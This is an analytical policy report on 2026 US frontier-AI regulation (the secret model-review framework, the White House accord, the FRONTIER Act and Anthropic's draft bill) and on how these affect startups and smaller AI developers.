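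Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This helps reviewers, because an early version may behave differently from the finished product, but it makes developers wait when they are nearly ready to start selling. Suppose a small laboratory has one model and spends $4 million a month on staff and computing. A 30-day review that left its staff with little to do could cost it up to $4 million plus a month's sales, whereas Google would have many other products to sell during a review.

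Few small laboratories are likely to face such delays soon. Sources told Axios that the framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The main exceptions would be small closed-model developers close to the frontier. They have the most reason to want a clear definition of "state-of-the-art", because without one they can't tell whether to plan for a delay.

### Open-weight models

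The framework excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. One possible reason is that anyone can keep a copy of a published model, so the government could no longer control who used it. The government could still review a model before publication, when only the developer has a copy.

This exemption should help small open-weight developers catch up with the leaders, because they avoid the delay, the secure storage and the limits on their own staff. But some of them told Nolan that it could hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. A bank's purchasing department might treat a review as a certificate of safety, even though the executive order does not make it one. After the GDPR, websites were similarly more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones.

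This problem is more serious if customers find out which models the government has reviewed. If developers can't advertise a review, the exemption is mostly an advantage. If they can, letting open-weight developers volunteer for the same tests would be a simple remedy, but Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. The exemption also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that particularly worry Washington.

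The exemption for open-weight models may not last, because officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering adding these models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nvidia, a major American developer of open-weight models, had staff at the briefing, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before. These contacts don't show that Nvidia obtained the exemption, but a small open-weight developer has little chance of similar meetings if the government reconsiders it.

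### The letter from 28 organisations

On 9 September, 28 organisations signed a letter asking Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories included groups that rarely agree on regulation, such as the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. None of the signatories appears to be an AI developer.

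The letter argues mainly for public accountability, but it also claims that the secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories. It says that sharing the framework only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure", make regulatory capture possible and entrench the largest laboratories' models. It accepts that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security.

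The word "may" matters because the letter gives no example of a laboratory that lost a customer or an investor. The letter also groups together companies that the secrecy affects differently. A closed-model developer near the frontier can't prepare for the review, while an open-weight developer doesn't currently face one. Startups that build on other companies' models, which the letter does not mention, may have the strongest complaint. A competitor that is a trusted partner can start building on a new model weeks before they can. Rothrock says the latest model can let Legion finish in days a feature that would otherwise take weeks or months, so such a head start could matter a great deal.

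The government has since said that the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the agencies that Protect Democracy is suing. This suggests that a startup's chances of becoming a trusted partner depend on its existing relationship with a laboratory, which probably favours large customers. Legion's experience in June shows that being a paying customer was not enough.

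In *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, Chavez (2026) makes the market-structure argument in more detail, drawing on 25 years of starting and funding data companies. Chavez says that companies could manage strict privacy laws because they could read them, and that published rules even created businesses that helped others comply. Secret rules can't create such businesses, and they favour the companies that know them. Chavez was still about to finance two young AI companies and form a third, so the secrecy had made investment riskier but had not stopped it.

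Rothrock's evidence is more concrete, but it concerns the June directive. The framework might make another such directive less likely if it gave officials an earlier chance to raise concerns. Outsiders can't judge this without the text, so Rothrock has to decide, without knowing how likely another shutdown is, whether to move some of Legion's few engineers from product development to building backup systems.

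### The reasons for secrecy

The administration gave little explanation at first. On 3 August an official told Axios only that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. Mitchell reported two defences: national security and that the framework was still evolving. The second is weak because agencies routinely publish drafts, and the European code of practice went through three public drafts in five months.

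The national security defence is stronger. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that publishing a framework could show adversaries what the government checks and what it misses. But the government could still publish who conducts a review, how long it takes and how a company applies while keeping the tests secret. Florence and colleagues argue that the executive order makes this distinction, because it calls for a classified benchmark but does not say that the framework should be classified.

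In June, small companies lost another source of information about what government testers look for. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. The government reached an agreement with the group later that month, but on 30 October it refused to release any of the records it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 are messages telling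 laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The government cited three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and legal protection for internal deliberations and presidential communications. In its letter, it warned of "grave damage to national security" from disclosure. This seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the text later.

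The White House had still not published the framework by early December. Critics, including Representative Lori Trahan, have also asked Congress to act. Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian control.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump posted the short accord online after a White House lunch with technology executives. He signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. News reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump now prefers for AI, but its actual title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

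Each company promised four layers of controls. CNA reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates for putting the controls in place.

| Layer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and prevent unintended access to technical systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
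| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

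The dates add some substance to a text that originally had no timetable. The accord still has no penalties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Londono (2026) notes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that companies choose their own auditors. Londono considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation and raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the promises made in it.

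Meta seems to have had the most influence on the text. Semafor and Politico both reported that Mark Zuckerberg drafted it, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to others before the lunch. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

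A startup founder could not have taken this route, since it began with a seat at a state dinner. The route is better evidence of access turning into influence than anything from the AI summits, where nobody has shown that a small company changed a safety promise. But it is not yet evidence of regulatory capture, because the accord binds only the companies that signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

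The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The updated standards may eventually affect smaller developers more than the original page does, because insurers, customers or courts could start treating them as normal care. The reported terms don't mention a way for other companies to join the meetings. Such talks between competitors can raise antitrust concerns, and Anthropic has sought a waiver.

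### If these terms became the standard

The accord suggests that Congress might later turn its terms into law. The reported terms contain no revenue threshold, so a law that copied them would apply to any company training frontier models, however small.

A laboratory with 40 employees would need people to monitor its models during training and after release, and others to check their work, because a team can't credibly audit itself. It would also have to hire an outside evaluator and set up an independent board committee. A young company's board often consists of its founders and investors, so the laboratory might have to recruit new directors.

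To illustrate with invented costs, suppose a company employs two people to run the controls and two to check them, at $300,000 a year each. It also pays $800,000 a year for the outside assessment and $100,000 to each of two new directors. The total is $2.2 million a year, which is 22 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales and 0.02 percent for one with $10 billion. In practice the difference would be smaller, since a large company has more models to monitor and would pay more for its assessment.

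The signatories also already have much of this in place. Google, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, so they have independent directors who oversee their financial audits. According to the journalist Sanger (2026), many of the companies whose executives attended the lunch were already taking the steps in the accord. A law based on the accord would add little work for these companies, but a small competitor would have to set up most of the required measures from scratch.

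Existing frontier AI rules are more lenient towards small developers. The European code of practice relaxes its board and internal-audit requirements for small companies. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, and it exempts developers below its revenue threshold. Congress could avoid most of the problem by adding a similar threshold to the accord's terms, but small developers of powerful models would then be exempt from the checks.

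The review framework exempts open-weight models, but the accord's reported terms don't, even though Meta and Nvidia have released such models. Open-weight developers would also have difficulty monitoring their models after release, so a law would need either to exempt them from doing so or to accept substitutes, as the European code does.

Smaller laboratories might also struggle to find an auditor, because few people have the necessary expertise and six of the world's richest technology companies have agreed to hire one by the end of December. Demand should eventually attract more auditors and bring prices down, so small laboratories would benefit if any law took effect a few years after the large companies started hiring auditors.

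### The commitments of 2023

Joe Biden had reached a similar agreement in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including Cohere, Stability AI and Scale AI.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, then 8 more within two months | 6 |
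| Smaller model developers | Inflection AI, Cohere, Stability AI | None |
| Checks | Internal and external security testing before release | Internal controls, a checking team, outside assessment and board oversight |
| Public information | Reports on models' capabilities and limits, and ways to identify AI-generated content | No specific duty to publish |
| Security | Protection against theft of unreleased model weights | No separate promise about theft |

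The 2023 promises about particular models mostly applied to future models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4. Cohere and Stability AI could therefore sign without doing much testing of models behind the frontier. This made the commitments affordable for small companies, and the Seoul commitments used the same idea. The accord calls for a permanent organisation inside each company, which is harder to scale down.

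Sanger writes that the accord goes further than Biden's agreement in one respect, because companies will place outside experts in their development process with the power to raise the alarm. The published wording is weaker, since it promises an independent assessment of whether controls work but doesn't say where the assessors will be placed or whom they may warn outside the company.

The 2023 commitments did not stay voluntary for long, and small developers that ignored them soon found parts of them in other rules. Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, though Trump later revoked it. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, told Sanger that the government had known from the start that promises alone would not be enough. Buchanan, who has consulted for Anthropic, thinks Washington will have to act again. Zuckerberg has described the accord as "a start".

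## Bills in Congress and the startup lobby

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, but it had at least three detailed drafts to work from. Two came from the same pair of House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and Anthropic wrote the third. All three put the heaviest duties on the largest laboratories, yet much of the argument over them has been about startups.

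### From a discussion draft to a bill

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cybersecurity. In June they released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a House discussion draft, which legislators publish for criticism before introducing a bill. The draft covered frontier models, workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have restricted state AI laws for three years.

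The sponsors opened a public inbox for comments, so any founder could write to them, but reading the draft took more effort. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its writer needed about a week and the help of an AI model to get through the draft's 269 pages. OpenAI, by contrast, published a complete federal blueprint of its own on 2 June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

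Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

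Seven weeks after the draft's release, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which dropped the broad freeze. In a statement circulated by Trahan's office, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the improvements (Capitol Releases). Outside criticism probably changed this text, though no one has shown that it had a similar effect at the AI summits. But the critics known to have pressed for the change were state legislators and safety groups, and there is no sign that startups obtained any of it.

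### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including that of affiliates.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
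| Revenue over 36 months | No minimum | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added at this tier | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; send regular summaries of risks from internal use | Retain a licensed independent verification organization for continuous assessment |

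An independent verification organization is a private body that the Commerce Department would license to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The auditor at the middle tier only checks whether the company follows its own framework. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, puts about five companies in the top tier.

A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. The middle tier's revenue test is easy to pass, since $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year. The spending test matters much more, because $1 billion over three years is about $333 million a year, and very few startups spend that much on anything.

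The federal bill classifies developers by their AI spending over three years, while the state laws use $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would count as large in California but not under the federal bill. One with $100 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over the same periods would count as large only under the federal bill. Young, well-funded laboratories tend to resemble the second developer.

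*Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the spending test as a fix for the June draft, whose revenue-only thresholds let a rich laboratory with no sales train frontier models without any obligations. The fix is only partial, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to leave the lowest tier. A laboratory with billions of dollars but no sales stays in that tier however much it spends.

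The jump between tiers should matter less than it does under the state laws. A full set of duties, assumed earlier to cost $5 million a year, would equal 1.5 percent of yearly AI spending for a company at the federal threshold. Unlike California's law, the bill also gives a newly large developer at least 90 days to publish its framework, register and retain an auditor. Oddly, spending on security and evaluation counts towards the threshold, so a laboratory just below it could cross it by testing its models more thoroughly.

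Startups opposed SB 1047 partly because they expected officials to tighten its thresholds later. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them, and must consider raising them at least every two years. This is good for small developers but a drawback for safety, because if a dangerous capability becomes possible with a tenth of the computing, only Congress can lower the compute threshold in response.

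### What the lowest tier risks

The FRONTIER Act has harsher penalties for small frontier developers than California's SB 53, which sets no civil penalties for them. The Act allows up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a company that published its model report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. A judge would be unlikely to impose that on a first offender with 40 employees, but the company's lawyers and investors would have to consider the risk. The report must include mostly the same basic facts as the one California requires.

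The bill is also unclear about whose computing counts when a startup modifies an existing model. It counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On the most natural reading, a startup counts only its own computing, as under SB 53. On a broader reading, a startup that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model would also have to count the original developer's computing, and would become a frontier developer itself. A clearer definition would remove the doubt without reducing safety.

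Startups with no frontier model of their own have more to fear from the emergency powers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which broadly means a present or impending danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only if there is a new finding. An order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model unless it exempted them.

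Legion, the litigation software company, lost its best development model for 18 days in June. A 45-day order would be worse for a startup like that, and only the model's developer, not its customers, would have a right to an expedited hearing. The procedure would still be better than what Legion went through, because the secretary would have to give reasons, set conditions for ending the order, and lift it once the developer met them. An order could also be limited to particular users or purposes, so officials could stop a dangerous use and leave litigation software running. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on these grounds only through this section, though they might still find other grounds.

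### Too few auditors

The bill requires only companies in the top tier to hire a licensed verification organization. The requirement takes effect a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first organization with room for a client, or 90 days after a company enters the tier, whichever is later. It does not take effect if no organization qualifies for a license.

Companies in the middle tier have no such protection. Their first audits are due a year after the law is enacted, or 90 days after a company enters the tier, even if there are too few auditors. The bill requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The verification organizations, whose clients will be the richest companies in the industry, will want the same people.

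Smaller firms could struggle to hire auditors. Suppose 80 people in the country are qualified. Five very large developers need ten each for continuous assessment, which leaves 30. If 15 large developers need three each for their yearly audits, they will be competing for 30 people when they need 45. Some will pay far more than they expected, and others will miss the deadline and risk penalties of up to $1 million a day. All these numbers are invented, but the largest developers would probably still be served first, because a specialist will usually prefer a permanent contract with Google to a few weeks at a smaller laboratory.

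The bill's liability rules make this worse. A licensed verification organization is immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The bill defines an assessment as a review of a very large developer, so the immunity doesn't seem to cover the yearly audits of middle-tier developers. An auditor of a smaller company would then face more legal risk while earning a smaller fee.

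Companies that enter the top tier late also get less time. The bill's one-year period starts only once, when the first suitable licence is issued. A company that grew into the tier several years later would have 90 days to find an organization with spare capacity and no conflict of interest. However, licensed organizations may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, which gives small testing firms a way into the business and should help increase the supply of auditors.

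The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed organizations, their capacity to meet demand and any barriers to entry. This review is the bill's main way of spotting a shortage, but it covers only licensed organizations, while the companies most exposed to a shortage use ordinary auditors. The first report is also due a year after enactment, when the first middle-tier audits are due, so it would come too late to warn of a shortage of auditors for them. Congress would then have to pass an amendment to act on the findings. Adding the middle tier's auditors to the review and asking for the first report after nine months would fix most of these problems.

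Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification model, welcomed the bill. It says it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier laboratories, which suggests it is not supporting the bill on a large developer's behalf.

### Which state laws would survive

Companies have wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws since well before these drafts. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on such laws 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

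The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause was much narrower than either. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for incident reporting, outside auditing and verification, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors aimed it at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would not have affected laws of general application, protections for children, or state rules for companies that use or deploy AI.

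The clause would have done almost nothing for most startups. The three laws it targeted barely apply to them, and the privacy and age-verification laws that founders complain about would have stayed in force. The clause might even have hurt startups, because a state legislature that could no longer regulate model developers might have regulated the companies that deploy the models instead, and many of those are startups.

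This also shows that the best-known cost estimate has little to do with the bill. In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Amazon, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025. A clause aimed at three frontier laws would leave nearly all such bills untouched and could produce only a small part of any saving.

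On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption". It would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law and keep those that protect them more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models, and that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes this version more likely to advance than the one in July.

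A floor raises a problem for developers near the thresholds, because a state law can be stronger for one company and weaker for another. Of the two developers described earlier, Illinois would require an audit only of the one with $600 million in yearly revenue, and the federal bill only of the one with $1.2 billion in spending. A court could call the Illinois law more protective because it covers the first company, or less protective because it does not cover the second. If both laws stood, each company would have to follow only one audit rule, but it would need to track both to know which. A large laboratory covered by both laws could probably use one auditor for the two.

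Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored Utah's frontier bill, wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His bill used the same 10^26 threshold and failed after the White House called it "unfixable". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the December panel Keith covered that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. That may be the best available outcome for small developers, because a federal law as strong as any state's would give legislatures less reason to write their own.

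### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 line

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed federal rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. On 16 October, the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

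The leaked text is 37 pages long and unfinished, with an empty findings section and three possible titles. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend one for an initial 45 days. The commerce secretary would need a judge's approval, whereas the FRONTIER Act doesn't require one before an order takes effect.

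Requiring a judge's approval may reassure startups that depend on these models, but the draft would not necessarily have saved Legion. Baker Botts reads it as barring every other federal agency from suspending a model, but Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says it doesn't replace the government's export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's reply to critics at length and objects to the court procedure, arguing that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards.

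David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, objected on behalf of startups. He wrote on 17 October that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A year earlier, he had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

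The objection is partly right. The draft calls anyone who trains a model above 10^25 operations a frontier developer, and that line is well behind the frontier, since xAI passed ten times as much in early 2025. It will also get cheaper to cross. Suppose 10^18 operations cost $1, the price used earlier for SB 1047, and that the price halves every two years:

| Year | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
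|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 2028 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 2030 | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| 2032 | $1.25 million | $12.5 million |

A well-funded startup can already afford the first figure. On these assumptions, the price falls tenfold in about six and a half years, so a company with a given budget would reach the lower threshold that much sooner than the FRONTIER Act's. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030, and all of them would also exceed the lower threshold of 10^25.

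Most startups never train a large model from scratch, and cheaper computing won't give them a reason to if they can rent or download a better one. Sacks's claim about "most of Silicon Valley" would be much closer to the truth if fine-tuning a large model made a startup its developer. Anthropic's draft could be read that way, because its operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, much as the FRONTIER Act's does. Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 already took more than 10^25 operations to train, so on this reading anyone who fine-tuned it would be a frontier developer. One extra sentence in the draft could fix this defect.

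The duties a startup would have after crossing the line also matter. Rijo describes the main duties as falling on the biggest laboratories, and the draft has a $500 million revenue test that cheaper computing doesn't affect. Anthropic's published framework goes further and covers a developer only if it also has high revenue or spending. Sacks has found a gap between Anthropic's bill and Anthropic's own proposal, which would be easy to close by adding the framework's revenue and spending tests to the draft's basic definition. Growth in computing alone could then never bring a startup under the law.

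The lower compute threshold has a safety rationale. If developers keep reaching the same capabilities with less computing, a rich laboratory could build a dangerous system using fewer than 10^26 operations. Combining a low compute threshold with a high financial threshold covers that laboratory and exempts small ones, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous system.

In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos makes a more careful argument than Sacks. Provos accepts that the threshold spares small laboratories, but says it gives incumbents an advantage above that level, where the kind of safety organisation Anthropic already has becomes a legal condition for releasing a model. On this account, a startup can experiment freely only until it becomes a serious competitor. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold",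 but the magazine replied that a handful of promising ones arguably soon could.

Those few startups are the most likely to challenge Anthropic, so Provos has identified the right companies to worry about. The paperwork is unlikely to stop them, since $5 million is half a percent of a $1 billion research budget, but a long delay to a company's only model could. In an exchange with Sacks reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies. His intentions are hard to verify, but the draft would put its heaviest burdens on Anthropic as well as on its rivals.

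The draft's history is better evidence of unequal access than of capture. Cimino says federal policymakers wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic shared one with a few congressional offices. Few startups get such a request or could answer it with 37 pages of legal text. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after a backlash from safety advocates. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Cimino listed four main criticisms, which did not include Sacks's complaint about startups: preemption, the power to block models, the level of harm that triggers action, and the lack of updates after the summer's security incidents.

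### Who speaks for startups

Startups rarely speak for themselves in these debates, and the groups that speak for them mostly depend on money from larger organizations. Engine, a nonprofit that has lobbied for startups since 2011, has received funding from Google. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed the American Innovators Network, a coalition that launched in 2025 to work on state AI laws. The CCIA advocates for large technology companies but also for small ones. Its head, Matt Schruers, warned at the December panel that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

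Olson's theory predicts this funding. The funding doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it affects which issues get a campaign. An organisation with Google funding is likely to put more effort into issues on which Google and startups agree.

Political committees have far more money than any of these groups. Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new pro-AI super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The best known, Leading the Future, had early backing from both Andreessen Horowitz, an investor that calls itself a defender of small companies, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, the largest laboratory. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Meta put another $65 million into the midterm elections and then, unusually, withdrew $25 million of it.

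Whether an investor's interests match a founder's depends on the policy question and on what else the investor owns. The table compares a startup that builds on other companies' models with an investor that owns part of both that startup and a large AI lab.

| Proposal | Startup | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| One national privacy rule | Gains | Gains |
| Fewer safety duties for frontier developers | Little direct effect | Gains |
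| Moving liability from model developers to deployers | Loses | Depends on which stake is worth more |
| Restricting foreign open-weight models | Loses a cheap supplier | May gain, if its laboratory loses a competitor |

Investors and founders agree on many issues, including the cost of following dozens of differing state laws (first row), so investors can honestly claim to speak for founders on these. In most of the frontier bills (second row), a founder has little at stake and the investor may have billions. When a venture firm says that a frontier bill threatens startups, the claim therefore depends on which startups would owe a duty under the text. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would owe a duty if it had used more than 10^26 operations, which costs $100 million at the price assumed above.

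Investors can reply that they fund companies that don't exist yet, and that a founder with a contract-search tool today may want to train a frontier model in five years. Nobody else in Washington has much reason to defend that future company. This is a fair point about the middle tier and the shortage of auditors, but it doesn't justify telling the founders of ordinary software companies that the bill is about them.

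### Safety talks between competitors

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, fearing that AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. He also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two laboratories may independently decide to delay a model, but if they agree to delay, a court could treat it like an agreement between factories to produce less. Sharing a method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons carries much less legal risk, because it doesn't limit what either company sells.

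On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will need more evidence than similar public statements, which don't prove an agreement. But the suit gives the laboratories a reason to want legal protection before they discuss the pace of development.

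Smaller developers have a different complaint from the subscribers'. If only the four leading laboratories slowed down, their smaller rivals would have time to catch up, but a slowdown that binds everyone could keep companies in their current ranking. Cimino says Anthropic will explore ways for the government to adjust the pace of frontier development across the industry. Such a rule could still be justified if the risks are as serious as Amodei thinks, but the companies trailing the leaders would have good reason to want a part in designing it.

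Shared safety standards could also shut out rivals. If the leading laboratories agreed on an expensive test and large customers began to require it, a small developer could lose sales even though no law had changed. The laboratories' best answer is that the waiver Amodei wants is narrow and that discussing a test isn't the same as dividing up a market. At present, a small developer that lost business to an exclusionary standard could bring an antitrust suit, but a broad waiver could remove that option.

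## Proposals for including smaller developers

The right to sue over a safety standard is a poor substitute for a say in writing it. Since 1996, Congress has required certain agencies to convene panels that give small firms a say before the agencies propose some federal rules. Congress did not create the panels with AI in mind, but they have a 30-year record, which most ideas for including small AI developers lack.

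### Small-business review panels

The small-business panel law, reproduced by FindLaw, applies when an agency plans a rule that would have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses or other small organisations. The agency notifies the chief counsel for advocacy at the Small Business Administration (SBA), an official who argues for small firms inside the government. Within 15 days, the chief counsel names people who can speak for the affected firms. The agency then convenes a panel of federal employees from its own staff, the chief counsel's office and the White House office that reviews regulations. The panel shows the firms' representatives any draft, collects their advice and reports within 60 days. Its report goes into the rule's public record, and the agency changes the rule "where appropriate".

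The small firms advise the panel but don't sit on it, and the law provides no money for their time. They do see the agency's plans earlier than ordinary commenters, before the proposal is published.

Evaluations of the panels differ. *Estimating the Effect of Small Business Panel Reform*, by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, describes them as a success. After a panel on pollution from small petrol engines, the Environmental Protection Agency extended deadlines and simplified certification. These changes saved small businesses $36.4 million in first-year costs and $5.6 million a year in recurring costs. A panel on confined spaces in construction led to simpler definitions, which saved $8.2 million a year.

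*Gaming the Rules* (Weatherford and White, 2014), written for the Center for Effective Government, a group that wanted stronger public protections, took nearly the opposite view. It examined 20 panels from 1998 to 2012. Agencies had finished 17 of the rules involved, and it judged that the panels had weakened at least eight of them. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one evaluator can count an exemption as a saving while the other counts it as a lost protection. Neither shows what the agencies would have done after reading ordinary comments alone.

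For *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2016), the federal audit office, GAO, interviewed 57 of the 69 representatives who had advised four panels on mortgage rules. Thirty-six thought the bureau had at least partly considered their comments, but only seven were satisfied with the final rules. Two-thirds said they had too little time for at least one topic. Discussion centred on the alternatives the bureau had brought. Officials said they did not always have the data to assess the firms' own ideas, so an AI startup in the same position would do well to bring cost figures.

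#### Trade groups and delay

The panels' worst problem is capture by trade associations. Associations nominated representatives, attended as "helpers" and drafted comments for small firms to submit. The panel on silica dust had 16 helpers and other participants who were not small-firm representatives. By 2014, one engineer who had advised at least eight panels worked for a company with more than 50,000 employees. The SBA's Office of Advocacy encouraged some of this, telling one association to have three members comment separately because "it will carry more weight" even if they all wrote the same thing.

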